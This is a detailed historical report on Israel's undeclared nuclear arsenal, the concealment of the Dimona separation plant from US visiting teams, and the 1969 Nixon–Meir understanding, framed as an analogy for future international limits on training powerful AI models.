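# Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal and the quiet tolerance of a treaty holdout

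## Israel, the bomb and the treaty it did not join

Outside analysts believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, but Israel has never confirmed this or openly tested a weapon. It has also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Since 1969 the United States, Israel's closest ally and one of the treaty's founders, has neither pressed Israel to disarm nor spoken officially of the arsenal. According to Ta Nea's *Το Ισραήλ διαθέτει επίσης πρόγραμμα πυρηνικών όπλων* (2025), a Greek newspaper's summary of CNN reporting, Israel is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states that neither confirms nor denies having the weapons. A future international limit on a dangerous technology, such as a cap on training the most powerful AI models, could face the same situation, in which one state stays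 outside the agreement and nobody acknowledges the forbidden capability that everyone knows it has.

### The treaty's bargain

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five qualify: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Every other member promises never to acquire the weapons. In exchange, these members keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The disarmament promise falls mainly on the five and has no deadline, which is a long-standing complaint at the review conferences that members normally hold every five years.

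The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses safeguards to check that treaty members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each of these members declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declared quantities with what they measure on site to detect any diversion to weapons. A state outside the treaty has no such obligation, but it may accept safeguards on a single facility, often because a foreign supplier insists. Israel has done so for a small research reactor at Soreq. The IAEA has never monitored the much larger reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. When reporters asked the agency about recent construction there, it answered that Israel had no obligation to provide information on facilities other than Soreq, as Neta Bar reports in *Satellite images reveal new reactor at Dimona nuclear research center*.

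A holdout is a state outside an agreement that most comparable states have joined. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has few. *În vreme ce atacă Iranul, Israelul are propriul program nuclear militar*, a June 2025 article on the Romanian news site HotNews.ro, lists five: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan. Bar counts only the four that never signed, which excludes North Korea because it joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Sudan has existed only since 2011 and has no nuclear programme. The other four have nuclear weapons, and only Israel does not acknowledge having them.

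Israel had not exploded a nuclear device by the treaty's cut-off date of January 1967, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons and would first have to give up its arsenal.

### A reactor in the Negev

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and most of what outsiders know about Israel's programme concerns plutonium. A reactor that runs on natural uranium, with heavy water to slow the neutrons, turns a small part of its fuel into plutonium. Chemists must then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium in a shielded facility called a separation or reprocessing plant. Many countries have research reactors, but a separation plant next to the reactor is much harder to pass off as research.

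Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion began a secret feasibility study in 1955 and assigned it to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the Defence Ministry. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), Israel turned first to the United States, asking in 1956 for a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor. American officials replied that a reactor able to produce plutonium required stricter controls, and Israel dropped the request.

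France was more willing to help. When France and Britain attacked Egypt alongside Israel in the Suez campaign of 1956, the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against all three. The French government became more determined to build its own bomb and agreed to help Israel build one. In October 1957 Peres signed for a large plutonium-producing reactor, comparable to a French one at Marcoule, in place of the small research reactor the two sides had agreed on a year earlier. Digging at the site was under way in 1958. In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which was shipped from Britain under a promise of peaceful use. The small American reactor at Soreq served as cover for the project.

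The separation plant was kept secret even within the secret nuclear project. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, Israel bought the plant from the French company Saint Gobain in a deal apart from the official agreement, and the company kept working after President de Gaulle ended his government's part in 1960. The Archive's account is in a briefing book that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020).

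American diplomats heard of the Dimona reactor in the summer of 1960, when an employee of the American firm building Soreq repeated what an Israeli oil executive had told him. That September Addy Cohen, an Israeli Treasury official, was showing Ambassador Ogden Reid development projects from a helicopter when someone on board asked about a large construction site. "Why, that's a textile plant," Cohen answered. The line later became famous as an official cover story. At 87, Cohen told the two historians that he had improvised it. He said he had been thinking of a real textile plant at Dimona, designed by a relative of his wife. But in December 1960 he had explained that "that was our story at the time", which sounds more deliberate.

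By then the story had collapsed. On 21 December 1960 Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the reactor was "exclusively for peaceful purposes". American analysts did not believe it. The CIA's estimate of 8 December had named plutonium for weapons as at least one major purpose of the site, and on 2 December a committee of atomic intelligence experts had listed a separation plant as part of the project. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe the committee's report as the only known American intelligence report to get this right. They cannot say why the finding disappeared from the later reports they have found, all of which, until the late 1960s, treated the plant as something Israel had yet to decide on.

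### What the American visitors saw

President Eisenhower had only weeks left in office and did not force a confrontation, but his successor, John F. Kennedy, did. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* shows that Kennedy thought the Israeli programme a serious proliferation risk and insisted on periodic inspections. American scientists visited in 1961 and 1962. In 1963 Kennedy demanded visits twice a year, and after a hard exchange of letters the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, agreed to "periodic visits". In practice they took place about once a year until 1969, when they ended as part of the understanding between President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir. The Archive's 2020 text counts nine visiting teams, while *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) counts eight visits.

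The visits differed from safeguards inspections in most important respects. The scientists came by invitation, on dates the two governments haggled over. The 1964 team of three spent about eleven hours at the site. For 1965 the Americans asked for two days and Eshkol gave them one, after first trying to postpone the visit until the Israeli elections that November. Three American agencies called his reason for the delay a flimsy pretext and calculated that two years without a visit would allow Israel to produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. Even the fact of a visit was sensitive. One team was instructed to say afterwards, if asked, that Dimona was one of several installations they had seen, according to a document held by the National Security Archive.

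The Israeli staff spent weeks preparing for each visiting team. They concealed the six-storey underground separation plant, disguised other parts of the complex, and presented Dimona as a training centre for a future nuclear power industry. In 1965 its director, Emanuel Pratt, told the visitors that the used fuel would probably go back to France for processing, but none ever did. Israel finished the separation plant that year, began making weapons-grade plutonium in 1966, and processed the reactor's fuel itself every six months.

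The visitors' reports grew more confident over the same period. In 1965 the team saw "no near term possibility of a weapons development program". In 1966 the scientists admitted a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the last visit, and advised American intelligence to watch the whole country for a hidden plant. The preliminary report of April 1967 stated flatly that no separation plant existed or was being built at Dimona.

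American analysts made this error because they wrongly assumed that Israel had no separation plant. They reasonably inferred that they would have warning of a bomb, since Israel could not make one without a plant and building the plant would take long enough for them to notice. In 1964 the visiting team put the warning time at two or three years, and later teams put it at 12 to 18 months for the plant. They got no such warning because the plant already existed.

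Robert Webber, the US science attaché in Tel Aviv, was sure that Israel intended to build nuclear weapons. In February 1967 Israeli informants told the embassy that the separation plant was finished or nearly so and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence chief, Thomas Hughes, doubted the timetable but asked that the next inspection team look into the claims. Nobody has established whether that team, which denied that the plant existed, knew of them. Cohen and Burr leave open whether some officials in Washington sensed the truth and preferred not to acknowledge it.

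In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission could not account for highly enriched uranium missing from a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Some American intelligence officials came to think it had gone to Israel. No investigation has proved this, and ordinary processing losses may explain some or all of the shortfall.

### The first devices

The best evidence for when Israel first had a usable device comes from an Israeli participant whose testimony was published in 2017, after his death. As Cohen and Burr summarise it, Israel secretly assembled two or three implosion devices, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core, during the crisis before the Six-Day War of June 1967. It planned to set one off as a demonstration if the country's existence came into danger. One man's recollection, published fifty years later, would be weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with plutonium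 production from 1966 and with informants' reports in February 1967 that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks.

Other sources give similar dates. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) cites one institute that dates the first weapons to 1967–1968 and another, Global Security, that says Israel had two bombs by the start of the war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) infers from declassified American documents only that Israel may have assembled its first weapons in the late 1960s, and the CIA concluded in 1968 that production had begun. The dates may differ partly because some sources count a device assembled in an emergency, while others count only a weapon that an air force can deliver.

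### Ninety warheads and the plutonium for more

In November 2026 Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Israel had about 90 warheads, the same as in the previous edition. The National reported that they also cited the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an expert group, as saying that Israel had 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium at the start of 2025, enough in theory for 160 to 250 weapons.

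The larger figure comes from dividing Israel's plutonium stock by the amount in each warhead. Michael Horovitz, in *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs*, quotes the assumption of a fairly advanced fission warhead containing 4 to 5 kilograms. At 5 kilograms each, 800 kilograms of plutonium makes 160 weapons, and at 4 kilograms each, 1,000 kilograms makes 250. Horovitz presents these weapons as additional to the existing 90, but the panel's figure covers all the plutonium Israel has accumulated, so 160 to 250 is more likely the total.

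Israel National News' *Study* explains why Kristensen and Knight-Boyle do not calculate Israel's warhead count directly from its plutonium stock. Israel probably keeps some of the plutonium as a strategic reserve, as most nuclear states do, and it has little use for warheads it cannot deliver. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle estimate that it has up to 50 Jericho ballistic missiles, perhaps one or two F-16 squadrons with a nuclear role, and six submarines that may have one too. Ninety warheads at 4 to 5 kilograms each would use 360 to 450 kilograms of plutonium, leaving roughly half the stock unused.

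Both numbers are uncertain. The plutonium estimate depends on how hard Israel has run the Dimona reactor, and outsiders know little about that. A report of the January 1965 visit, held by the National Security Archive, gives the design power as 26 megawatts. Reactors of this type make very roughly a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so at that power and 300 days a year Dimona would yield about 8 kilograms annually, or under 500 kilograms in sixty years. A stock of 800 kilograms or more implies a considerably higher average power, which no inspector has checked. The figure of 90 warheads has less independent support than its frequent repetition suggests, because SIPRI, whose yearbook many news reports cite, takes its tables from the *Bulletin* series.

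The Dimona reactor started up in the 1960s and is more than 20 years past its planned life of about 40 years. Israeli officials reportedly want to keep it running until 2040. Export controls on states outside the NPT would make a replacement hard to buy abroad. Satellite images since 2021 show the largest construction project at the site in decades, with a deep multistorey excavation and access tunnels near the reactor. The Associated Press consulted seven experts in September 2025. All seven linked the project to the weapons programme, and three thought it was a new heavy-water reactor, according to the Arms Control Association. Images from 2026 show a circular structure about as wide as the existing reactor. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle see no indication yet that it belongs to a reactor, and say it could be a storage tank. If Dimona were under safeguards, Israel would have had to tell the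 IAEA what it was building.

### Opacity

Opacity, or *amimut* in Hebrew, is Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. It makes Israel an undeclared holdout, a state outside the treaty that has the banned capability but does not admit it.

Secrecy differs from opacity, and Israel practised it first. In the 1960s Israeli officials hid a building and made false statements to American presidents. That kind of secrecy fails once outsiders learn the fact, but opacity can continue after everyone knows, because Israel withholds official acknowledgement. Opacity also requires no outright lie. Ben-Gurion gave a false account of Dimona, while later governments have repeated that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, which leaves open whether it has any. Israel still keeps secret the number of warheads, their design and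 the purpose of the new construction.

An openly nuclear-armed state has tested or announced its bomb, as India and Pakistan both did in 1998. It can publish a doctrine and make explicit nuclear threats, but once its possession is official, other governments must decide whether to punish it, accept it or protest. An opaque state gives up explicit threats, and other governments can avoid that decision.

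The policy does not give up deterrence. Even before Israel had a weapon, its leaders argued that uncertainty could deter its enemies. In 1964 President Johnson wanted to tell Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that American scientists had found Dimona peaceful. Eshkol objected that removing Nasser's uncertainty would harm both Israel and the United States. Robert Komer, a White House adviser, thought this was dangerous: "To appear to be going nuclear without really doing so is to invite trouble." Eshkol gave way that June, though historians have found no trace of such a message to Nasser. Komer, like the inspectors, assumed that Israel only appeared to be going nuclear. Once American officials learned otherwise, the policy could last only if they too declined to say what they knew.

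## The 1969 understanding between Nixon and Meir

American officials began to learn otherwise in the autumn of 1968, while negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom fighter-bombers to Israel. The NPT had opened for signature that summer, and the State and Defense Departments advised President Johnson to supply the jets only if Israel halted its nuclear weapons and missile programmes. Johnson would not set that condition, so Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense who conducted the talks, had to argue with the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, about what Israel had already promised.

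### Two meanings of "introduce"

Israel had pledged repeatedly since 1965 that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and Warnke wanted to know what that covered. According to Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, Rabin offered what he called a personal view, drawn from his military experience (he had led the Israeli army in the 1967 war), that a country introduced nuclear weapons when it tested one or officially acknowledged having them. Warnke answered that a country introduced them when it had all the physical components of a weapon. Israel could build an arsenal in secret and still keep its pledge under Rabin's definition, but it might already have broken the pledge under Warnke's.

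Rabin explained to Warnke that nuclear weapons existed to deter, and that for this "there must be public acknowledgment". American officials concluded that Israel would eventually want a publicly known nuclear force. They were wrong, but the expectation made an Israeli promise of silence look more valuable.

Johnson told Warnke to back off, and the two governments interpreted the letters that sealed the sale differently. Warnke wrote that the United States would treat "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" by a Middle Eastern power as introduction of nuclear weapons, and he reserved the right to cancel the sale if Israel acted against its pledge. On paper, Washington could stop the jets as soon as it concluded that Israel had a bomb. Warnke's wording comes from a government file declassified in 2014, which opens with a memo from Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson to President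 Nixon (Richardson, 1969, *Israel's Nuclear Program*).

Warnke thought that moment had more or less arrived. On 5 November he told Rabin that the United States had learned some facts about the Israeli programme that came as a "surprise and shock to us". Rabin asked what they were, but Warnke's answer is still classified. Years later Warnke told Cohen that Rabin's definition had made him realise Israel already had the bomb.

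### Warnke's memo and the study order

Nixon became president in January 1969 and had little enthusiasm for the treaty. On 5 February his White House told the departments that he would ratify it but forbade them to plan any pressure on other countries to sign, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). Morton Halperin was one of two staff members who lobbied Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, in favour of the treaty. According to Halperin, Kissinger told them that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere (Cohen and Burr, *Israel crosses the threshold*, 2006).

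Warnke had stayed on at the Pentagon until the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, could replace him. On 15 February he sent Laird a long memo calling the Israeli programme "the single most dangerous phenomenon in an area dangerous enough without nuclear weapons". He wanted a sustained effort to stop it, starting with an approach by the president and using heavy pressure. He also advised Laird to keep the subject out of the National Security Council because it was so sensitive.

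Laird agreed, and on 27 February asked for a meeting with Kissinger, Secretary of State William Rogers and the CIA director, Richard Helms. The meeting apparently never took place. Laird wrote again in March, partly because Israel was seeking a second high-speed American computer that the Pentagon thought could help it design a weapon. Rogers doubted that the computer would make much difference and suggested a study.

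Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, was as worried as Laird but less hopeful. On 3 April he told Rogers that Israel had probably authorized its technicians to develop the ability to build a bomb at short notice. It might keep every component ready and leave only the final assembly and test undone, which he called the "last wire" concept. He thought the United States could stop this only by openly threatening its whole relationship with Israel, which would do great political damage at home. Halfway measures, such as withholding some weapons, would be "futile and probably counterproductive".

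On 11 April, Kissinger issued National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). The National Security Council's *Israeli Nuclear Weapons Program* (1969) directed the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA to set out US options in three situations: the present one, one in which the United States but not the Arab states knew that Israel had completed a nuclear device, and one in which everyone knew that Israel was ready to deploy such weapons. So the White House was treating American knowledge and Arab knowledge as separate problems from the start.

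Kissinger excluded the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose job included preventing proliferation, and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose scientists had visited Dimona, from the study. Burr and Cohen suspect that he feared an alliance between the arms controllers and Laird. The White House classified even the study's title.

### Persuasion or pressure

The two departments finished their joint study at the end of May, a month late. They knew that Israel was deploying the Jericho, a missile with a range of about 300 miles that could carry a nuclear warhead. They had circumstantial evidence that Israel had acquired fissile material and unconfirmed reports that it had begun building weapons. For the study, they assumed that Israel had not yet put nuclear weapons into service but would do so within 18 months.

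U.S. officials agreed on much of the policy, including that Israel should sign the NPT and promise privately not to produce weapons. None of them thought Washington could make Israel give up the ability to build weapons, since it could not force Israel to destroy design data, let alone erase what its technicians knew. State Department officials also conceded that persuasion alone had already failed.

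They nevertheless wanted to begin with persuasion and keep sanctions in reserve. They thought a threat to cut off arms had a "fundamental built-in contradiction", because an Israel short of conventional weapons would have more reason to hurry towards nuclear ones. Israeli leaders would recognise this and doubt the threat. They would also expect American politicians to be reluctant to deny arms to a country under attack from Arab commandos. The State Department also hoped to arrange a peace settlement between Israel and its neighbours, and wanted to save its leverage in case that required pressure on Israel.

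Pentagon officials called the contradiction "more apparent than real" because Israel had complete conventional superiority and would keep it for at least a year, so the United States could withhold the jets for a time without endangering Israel. They wanted the president, or the secretaries of state and defense together, to summon Rabin and demand that Israel stop work on nuclear weapons and strategic missiles, accept inspections, and sign and ratify the treaty. They put the chance of getting assurances without a public confrontation at "say 75%", but gave no calculation. They added that waiting would not avoid a clash, because under Warnke's letter the United States would have to cancel the jets once Israel had nuclear weapons.

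The departments also disagreed about what signing the treaty would require. The State Department was ready to let Israel sign on the private understanding that it complied as long as it did not finish making a nuclear device. Inspectors would see only material in "peaceful" activities. The Pentagon objected that this would undermine inspection. The objection was reasonable, since the separation plant at Dimona could have gone uninspected. Under these terms, Israel might have joined the treaty with a nearly finished device.

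One observation in the joint study pointed towards the eventual policy. The drafters thought Israel's programme and its delay in signing had so far done little to change attitudes to the treaty outside the Middle East, because Israeli officials kept repeating, in public and in private, that they had no nuclear weapons.

### Packard's warning and Kissinger's alternative

A small group of senior officials under Kissinger met in June to settle the differences. The deputy defense secretary, David Packard, argued most strongly for pressure, though he had already reduced his demands. On 26 June he told the group that if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy weapons, "we could live with a secret research and development program". Richardson was willing to tell Israel that the United States might reconsider the Phantoms if a first approach failed. Kissinger wanted to avoid direct confrontation.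 The CIA's representative told them that Israel already had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads.

On 14 July Packard warned Laird that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". The United States would know about the weapons and keep quiet, while Israel alone decided what to do with them. He enclosed a plan for two meetings with Rabin. The Americans would not mention the jets at the first, but if Rabin stonewalled at the second, they would tell him that Israel's silence raised questions about future arms supplies. Packard believed that Kissinger, Richardson and Helms all supported the plan.

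By then Kissinger was working out a different position, in a long memo to Nixon with enclosures dated 19 July. He would have preferred an Israel without nuclear weapons, but he doubted that the United States could control the programme and thought Israel might already have them. He also believed "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". If the Arab states knew for certain, the Soviet Union might offer them a nuclear guarantee, tying them more closely to Moscow and raising the risk of American involvement. An unannounced bomb would not have these effects. Kissinger (1969) concluded in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, which the Wilson Center has put online, that persuading Israel to keep its weapons secret was "the one objective we might achieve".

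He also set out the case against this. The United States would be accepting "complicity", he wrote, by in effect telling Israel, "We know what Israel has, but we will close our eyes to it". That would be hard to defend after Washington's statements on limiting proliferation. It would also leave Israel free to let the world know "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had without breaking any promise. Packard saw the same objection, but Kissinger thought the alternatives were worse.

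The Jerusalem Post's *Nixon was concerned over Israeli nukes* quotes his explanation. If the United States withheld the Phantoms and Israel made that public, the White House would face "enormous political pressure" at home. It could not defend the decision without giving the reason, but if it gave the reason, "we will be the ones to make Israel's possession of nuclear weapons public". For anyone who thought publicity was the main danger, the strongest available sanction would cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

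It is unclear whether Nixon read the memo. Burr and Cohen found no evidence in the Nixon Library file that it reached him. According to the notes to *The Rogers Plan*, a chapter of the State Department's official documentary history, a Kissinger memo to the president was "sent for action", and Nixon approved a memo of 19 July with guidance for the meeting with Rabin. The notes also state that he then cancelled a council committee meeting on the subject planned for 16 July, but that order of events cannot be quite right. Nixon most likely approved some version of Kissinger's paper and decided the matter without a formal meeting.

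Nixon had already settled the most important point, whether to use the Phantoms as leverage. On 16 July Kissinger told Richardson by telephone that the president was "leery" of doing so, and Packard's plan went ahead without the threat that was supposed to back it.

### Three questions for Rabin

Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July. Richardson read a statement calling an Israeli bomb a tragedy for the Middle East and a direct threat to American security. He then asked for a report on Israel's study of the NPT, and for assurances that not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them and that Israel would not produce or deploy the Jericho.

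Rabin answered none of this. He pointed instead to the American visits to Dimona, which gave Washington "a close look at what Israel is doing in the nuclear field". Richardson replied that the visits did not remove the concern. The latest visit had taken place that month, and the Israelis had restricted it so tightly that Ambassador Walworth Barbour asked Prime Minister Golda Meir for another, without success. The American scientists also complained that their own government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort" in which they could ask direct questions.

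The pressure went no further than Richardson and Packard turning down Rabin's request to deliver the first Phantoms in August, a month early. When Richardson asked again on 28 August, Rabin replied that the subject was difficult for a government a month or so before an election, and Nixon accepted Rabin's suggestion to leave it for the prime minister's visit in September.

### The meeting of 26 September 1969

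In the days before Meir arrived, the State Department told Nixon, with the CIA's agreement, that "Israel might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Some analysts doubted that Israel had assembled a complete weapon, but they did not doubt that it soon could. Helms had also sent Nixon an envelope marked for the president's eyes only, which is now empty in the archives. Rogers still advised Nixon to ask Meir for a promise not to possess nuclear weapons, although his officials thought it was probably too late to get one.

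Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September while Kissinger sat with Rabin and Rogers elsewhere. Historians have found no record of the conversation in either country's archives, and Meir would say only, "I could not quote him then, and I will not quote him now." Nixon told Barbour that he had dictated a record, and Barbour and Sisco spent the autumn trying to see it. In December Harold Saunders, a member of Kissinger's staff, suggested telling the few people who had to carry out the president's policy what it was. Kissinger wrote "have never seen" on the note.

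The best evidence of what Nixon and Meir agreed comes from Kissinger's later memos to Nixon. Kissinger reminded him that he had stressed to Meir that Israel should "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program". By this account, Nixon conceded Rabin's argument of the previous November, since a weapon can be present without being visible. Even Kissinger knew of the conversation only from Nixon's briefing, and he did not know everything the two leaders had agreed. On 8 October he was still telling the president that Meir "may have made some commitment to you privately".

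Cohen and Burr infer that Meir probably admitted, openly or by implication, that Israel already had a nuclear capability. They note that Meir had believed since the early 1960s that Israel should tell the Americans the truth and explain itself. Nixon told a television interviewer in 1992 that he knew Israel had the bomb, though he would not name his source. An admission would also explain why American officials soon stopped asking for a promise of non-possession. But Nixon could have learned this from Helms, and no document confirms what Meir told him.

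Rabin gave Kissinger his answers to Richardson's three questions within two weeks of the meeting, and repeated them formally to Richardson on 15 October. He said Israel would consider the NPT after its elections and would deploy no missiles for at least three years. He defined "introduction" as the transformation of a country without nuclear weapons into "a nuclear weapon country". When Kissinger asked how a state could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, Rabin told him only that Israel preferred its own formulation.

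Rabin remarked to Richardson that this wording followed the NPT. Kissinger cited the same resemblance when he recommended accepting it. He read the answer as a private version of a non-nuclear member's main obligation, not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. But because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off, Israel could never become a nuclear-weapon state as the treaty defined it, whatever it built. Richardson, who was more sceptical, told Nixon on 17 October that the answer was "not directly responsive" and that the reply about missiles in effect confirmed that Israel meant to deploy them eventually.

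Kissinger's advice prevailed. On 6 November he wrote to Nixon that the Israeli wording would give the administration a "rationale for standing down", because the White House could now record an assurance that Israel would remain a non-nuclear state.

### What each side gave and got

Neither government has published or confirmed the understanding, so its terms have to be pieced together from Kissinger's memos, Rabin's answers and what the two governments did next. Each column lists what one side gave the other, and the rows do not match item for item.

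| Israel gave, and the United States got | The United States gave, and Israel got |
|---|---|
| No nuclear test | No more pressure to promise non-possession |
| No declaration or other visible sign of having nuclear weapons | No more visits to Dimona |
| No operational Jericho missiles for at least three years | No more pressure to sign the NPT |
| Probably, private candour about what it had | Phantom jets with no nuclear condition enforced |

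The evidence that Washington accepted Israel's position comes mostly from what American officials did. Nixon approved a message asking Meir to make a vigorous effort to win her cabinet's support for the treaty, and in January 1970 Sisco and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still thought Israel's signature was urgent. On 23 February Rabin met Kissinger alone and told him that, in the light of Meir's conversation with Nixon, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". He also asked for an assurance that Washington would not link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger made no commitment on arms and did not argue about the treaty, and the White House made no further effort to change Israel's mind. The State Department's *Preface* to the volume says that by that month Nixon and his advisers had "dropped the issue altogether", having obtained only a vague assurance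 about the "introduction" of nuclear weapons.

The end of the visits is even better evidence of a private bargain, because the officials responsible for them did not know that they had ended. In June 1970 Robert Munn, who worked on Israel at the State Department, was still trying to schedule the next one. Munn would have been told of an ordinary change of policy. Laird later recalled that Kissinger had kept the proposal away from the senior group for fear of being outvoted. Ending the visits also made practical sense. Once Nixon knew or strongly suspected the truth, another team would either find the hidden plant, which would force him to act, or miss it and certify something he did not believe.

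In this report, tacit tolerance refers to arrangements like this one, in which a state knows of a holdout's capability and chooses neither to punish nor to acknowledge it. As Packard had foreseen, the terms were generous to Israel. They did not limit how many weapons it could build or how much plutonium it could produce, and the only restriction with a time limit, on the missiles, expired after three years.

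### Why Nixon held back

Nixon left no known explanation, so historians have to reason from what he and Kissinger did and wrote at the time.

Cohen and Burr (2014) emphasize in *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?* that Nixon and Kissinger did not believe every country should be held to the same rule on nuclear weapons, and instead distinguished between friends and foes. Cohen and Burr add that Nixon seems to have found proliferation by close allies tolerable, and that he may have given some Israelis personal assurances before he took office.

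The Nixon Foundation, which exists to promote the president's legacy, portrays Nixon as having few options. In its account, he and Kissinger feared that an open dispute would lead to Soviet guarantees for the Arabs, and withholding the jets would have forced them to either reveal Israel's weapons or offer no public reason. This account matches Kissinger's memo but describes Nixon less well, because he had rejected using the jets as leverage by 16 July, before the memo was ready.

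Domestic politics mattered. When Rogers raised the subject on 17 February, Kissinger agreed that it was also "political", and his later warning about pressure over the Phantoms concerned American opinion. The sources do not show how much weight Nixon gave to domestic politics. The State Department's hope of saving its leverage for a peace settlement is a weaker explanation. Israel rejected the peace plan that Rogers proposed that December, and the department's historians describe limits to how hard Nixon and Kissinger would push Israel on a settlement too.

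The timing suggests that Nixon acted mainly from conviction. He had forbidden pressure on any country over the NPT two weeks after taking office, before Warnke wrote his memo. He already held this view before the September intelligence and Meir's candour, though both probably made the decision easier to live with. The quarrel between the departments also helped, since it left him without a joint recommendation to overrule.

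### Whether pressure could have worked

If the aim of the pressure was an Israel without nuclear weapons, it was very probably too late by 1969. Israel seems to have assembled its first devices in 1967, so officials in 1969 were debating how to prevent something that had already happened. Warnke wanted firm action but doubted that cancelling the jets would achieve much. The National Interest's *Documents Reveal Just How Freaked Out America Was Over Israel Building Nuclear* quotes his view that Israel would be "unable and unwilling to put the genie back in the bottle".

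The Pentagon's case is stronger for lesser aims, such as a freeze on missiles, a cap on plutonium or real inspection of Dimona. Israel depended heavily on American weapons after France, its main alternative supplier, imposed an arms embargo, and its generals would have been reluctant to give up a secure supply of aircraft for a few warheads. The Pentagon was proposing an early and credible threat at the highest level, so Sisco's objection that half-measures would fail does not refute its case. The plan's weak point was verification. Israel had misled Washington about Dimona for years and had always refused to let inspectors go where they liked. Without that access, a promise extracted by threat would have been worth little.

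In 1965, when he was still a Harvard professor, Kissinger told American officials in a briefing that nothing could dissuade Israel from building the bomb except "ironclad American security guarantees". *Israel's Nuclear Secrets That Peres Shared With Kissinger in 1965* (Pearls and Irritations, 2020) quotes the remark from the minutes. The 1969 study advised against such a guarantee because it would commit the United States without giving it any control over what Israel did, Congress was unwilling to approve it, and since 1967 Israel had put little faith in the promises of great powers. In July 1969 Nixon neither offered Meir's government a guarantee nor threatened it, so nobody can know how it would have responded to either.

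## Israel's side of the bargain: no declaration and no test

Under the 1969 understanding, Washington would leave Israel alone as long as Israel neither declared its weapons nor tested any. Israel has kept the first promise for more than half a century, despite slips by its prime ministers. Whether it kept the second depends on what an American satellite recorded over the far southern oceans in September 1979.

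### The formula and the censor

Israeli officials answer questions about the bomb with a single sentence: Israel will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. The sentence can pass for a denial without being one because "introduce" is ambiguous, and Rabin and Warnke had already read it in two different ways in 1968. In Arms Control Wonk's *Israel's bomb*, a collection of posts by arms control specialists, Michael Krepon compares Israel's pledge with those of India and China not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Unlike Israel's pledge, theirs presuppose that they have the weapons.

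Officials also say that the Dimona site is a civilian research facility. The Jerusalem Post reported that this was still the official position after Iranian missile barrages targeted the city.

The press answers to the Military Censor, a unit of the Israeli army that works under emergency regulations Britain issued in 1945, when it ruled Palestine. Journalists must submit articles on certain security subjects, including the nuclear programme, before publication, and the censor can cut or block them. The Supreme Court narrowed this power in 1989 by requiring near certainty of real harm to the state's security. In practice the censor lets Israeli media repeat what has already appeared abroad, so journalists write about the arsenal fairly freely as long as they attribute the facts to "foreign reports" or "foreign sources". The attribution has become so automatic that in July 2026 a writer for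 the Hebrew news site Kikar HaShabbat added "according to foreign publications" after mentioning the reactor at Dimona, though Ben-Gurion had announced its existence in the Knesset in 1960.

Israelis can therefore read what foreigners believe about their arsenal, such as the American estimate of 90 warheads, in their own newspapers without any Israeli official having confirmed it.

People with inside knowledge risk prosecution if they disclose it. Israeli security officers arrested Itzhak Yaakov, a retired general, in 2001 for showing his memoirs to people without clearance, and a court gave him a suspended sentence. His account of the 1967 plan to set off a demonstration device came out in 2017.

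### How an unadmitted weapon deters

To be deterred, an adversary must believe that the other side can do it unbearable damage and might really do so, but it can believe both without an announcement. Governments in the region could read the foreign estimates and watch Israel acquire missiles, aircraft and submarines able to carry the weapons. Peres, who had bought the reactor from France, came to regard the doubt itself as useful, writing in his autobiography that "there is tremendous power in ambiguity" (quoted in Israel Hayom, 2025).

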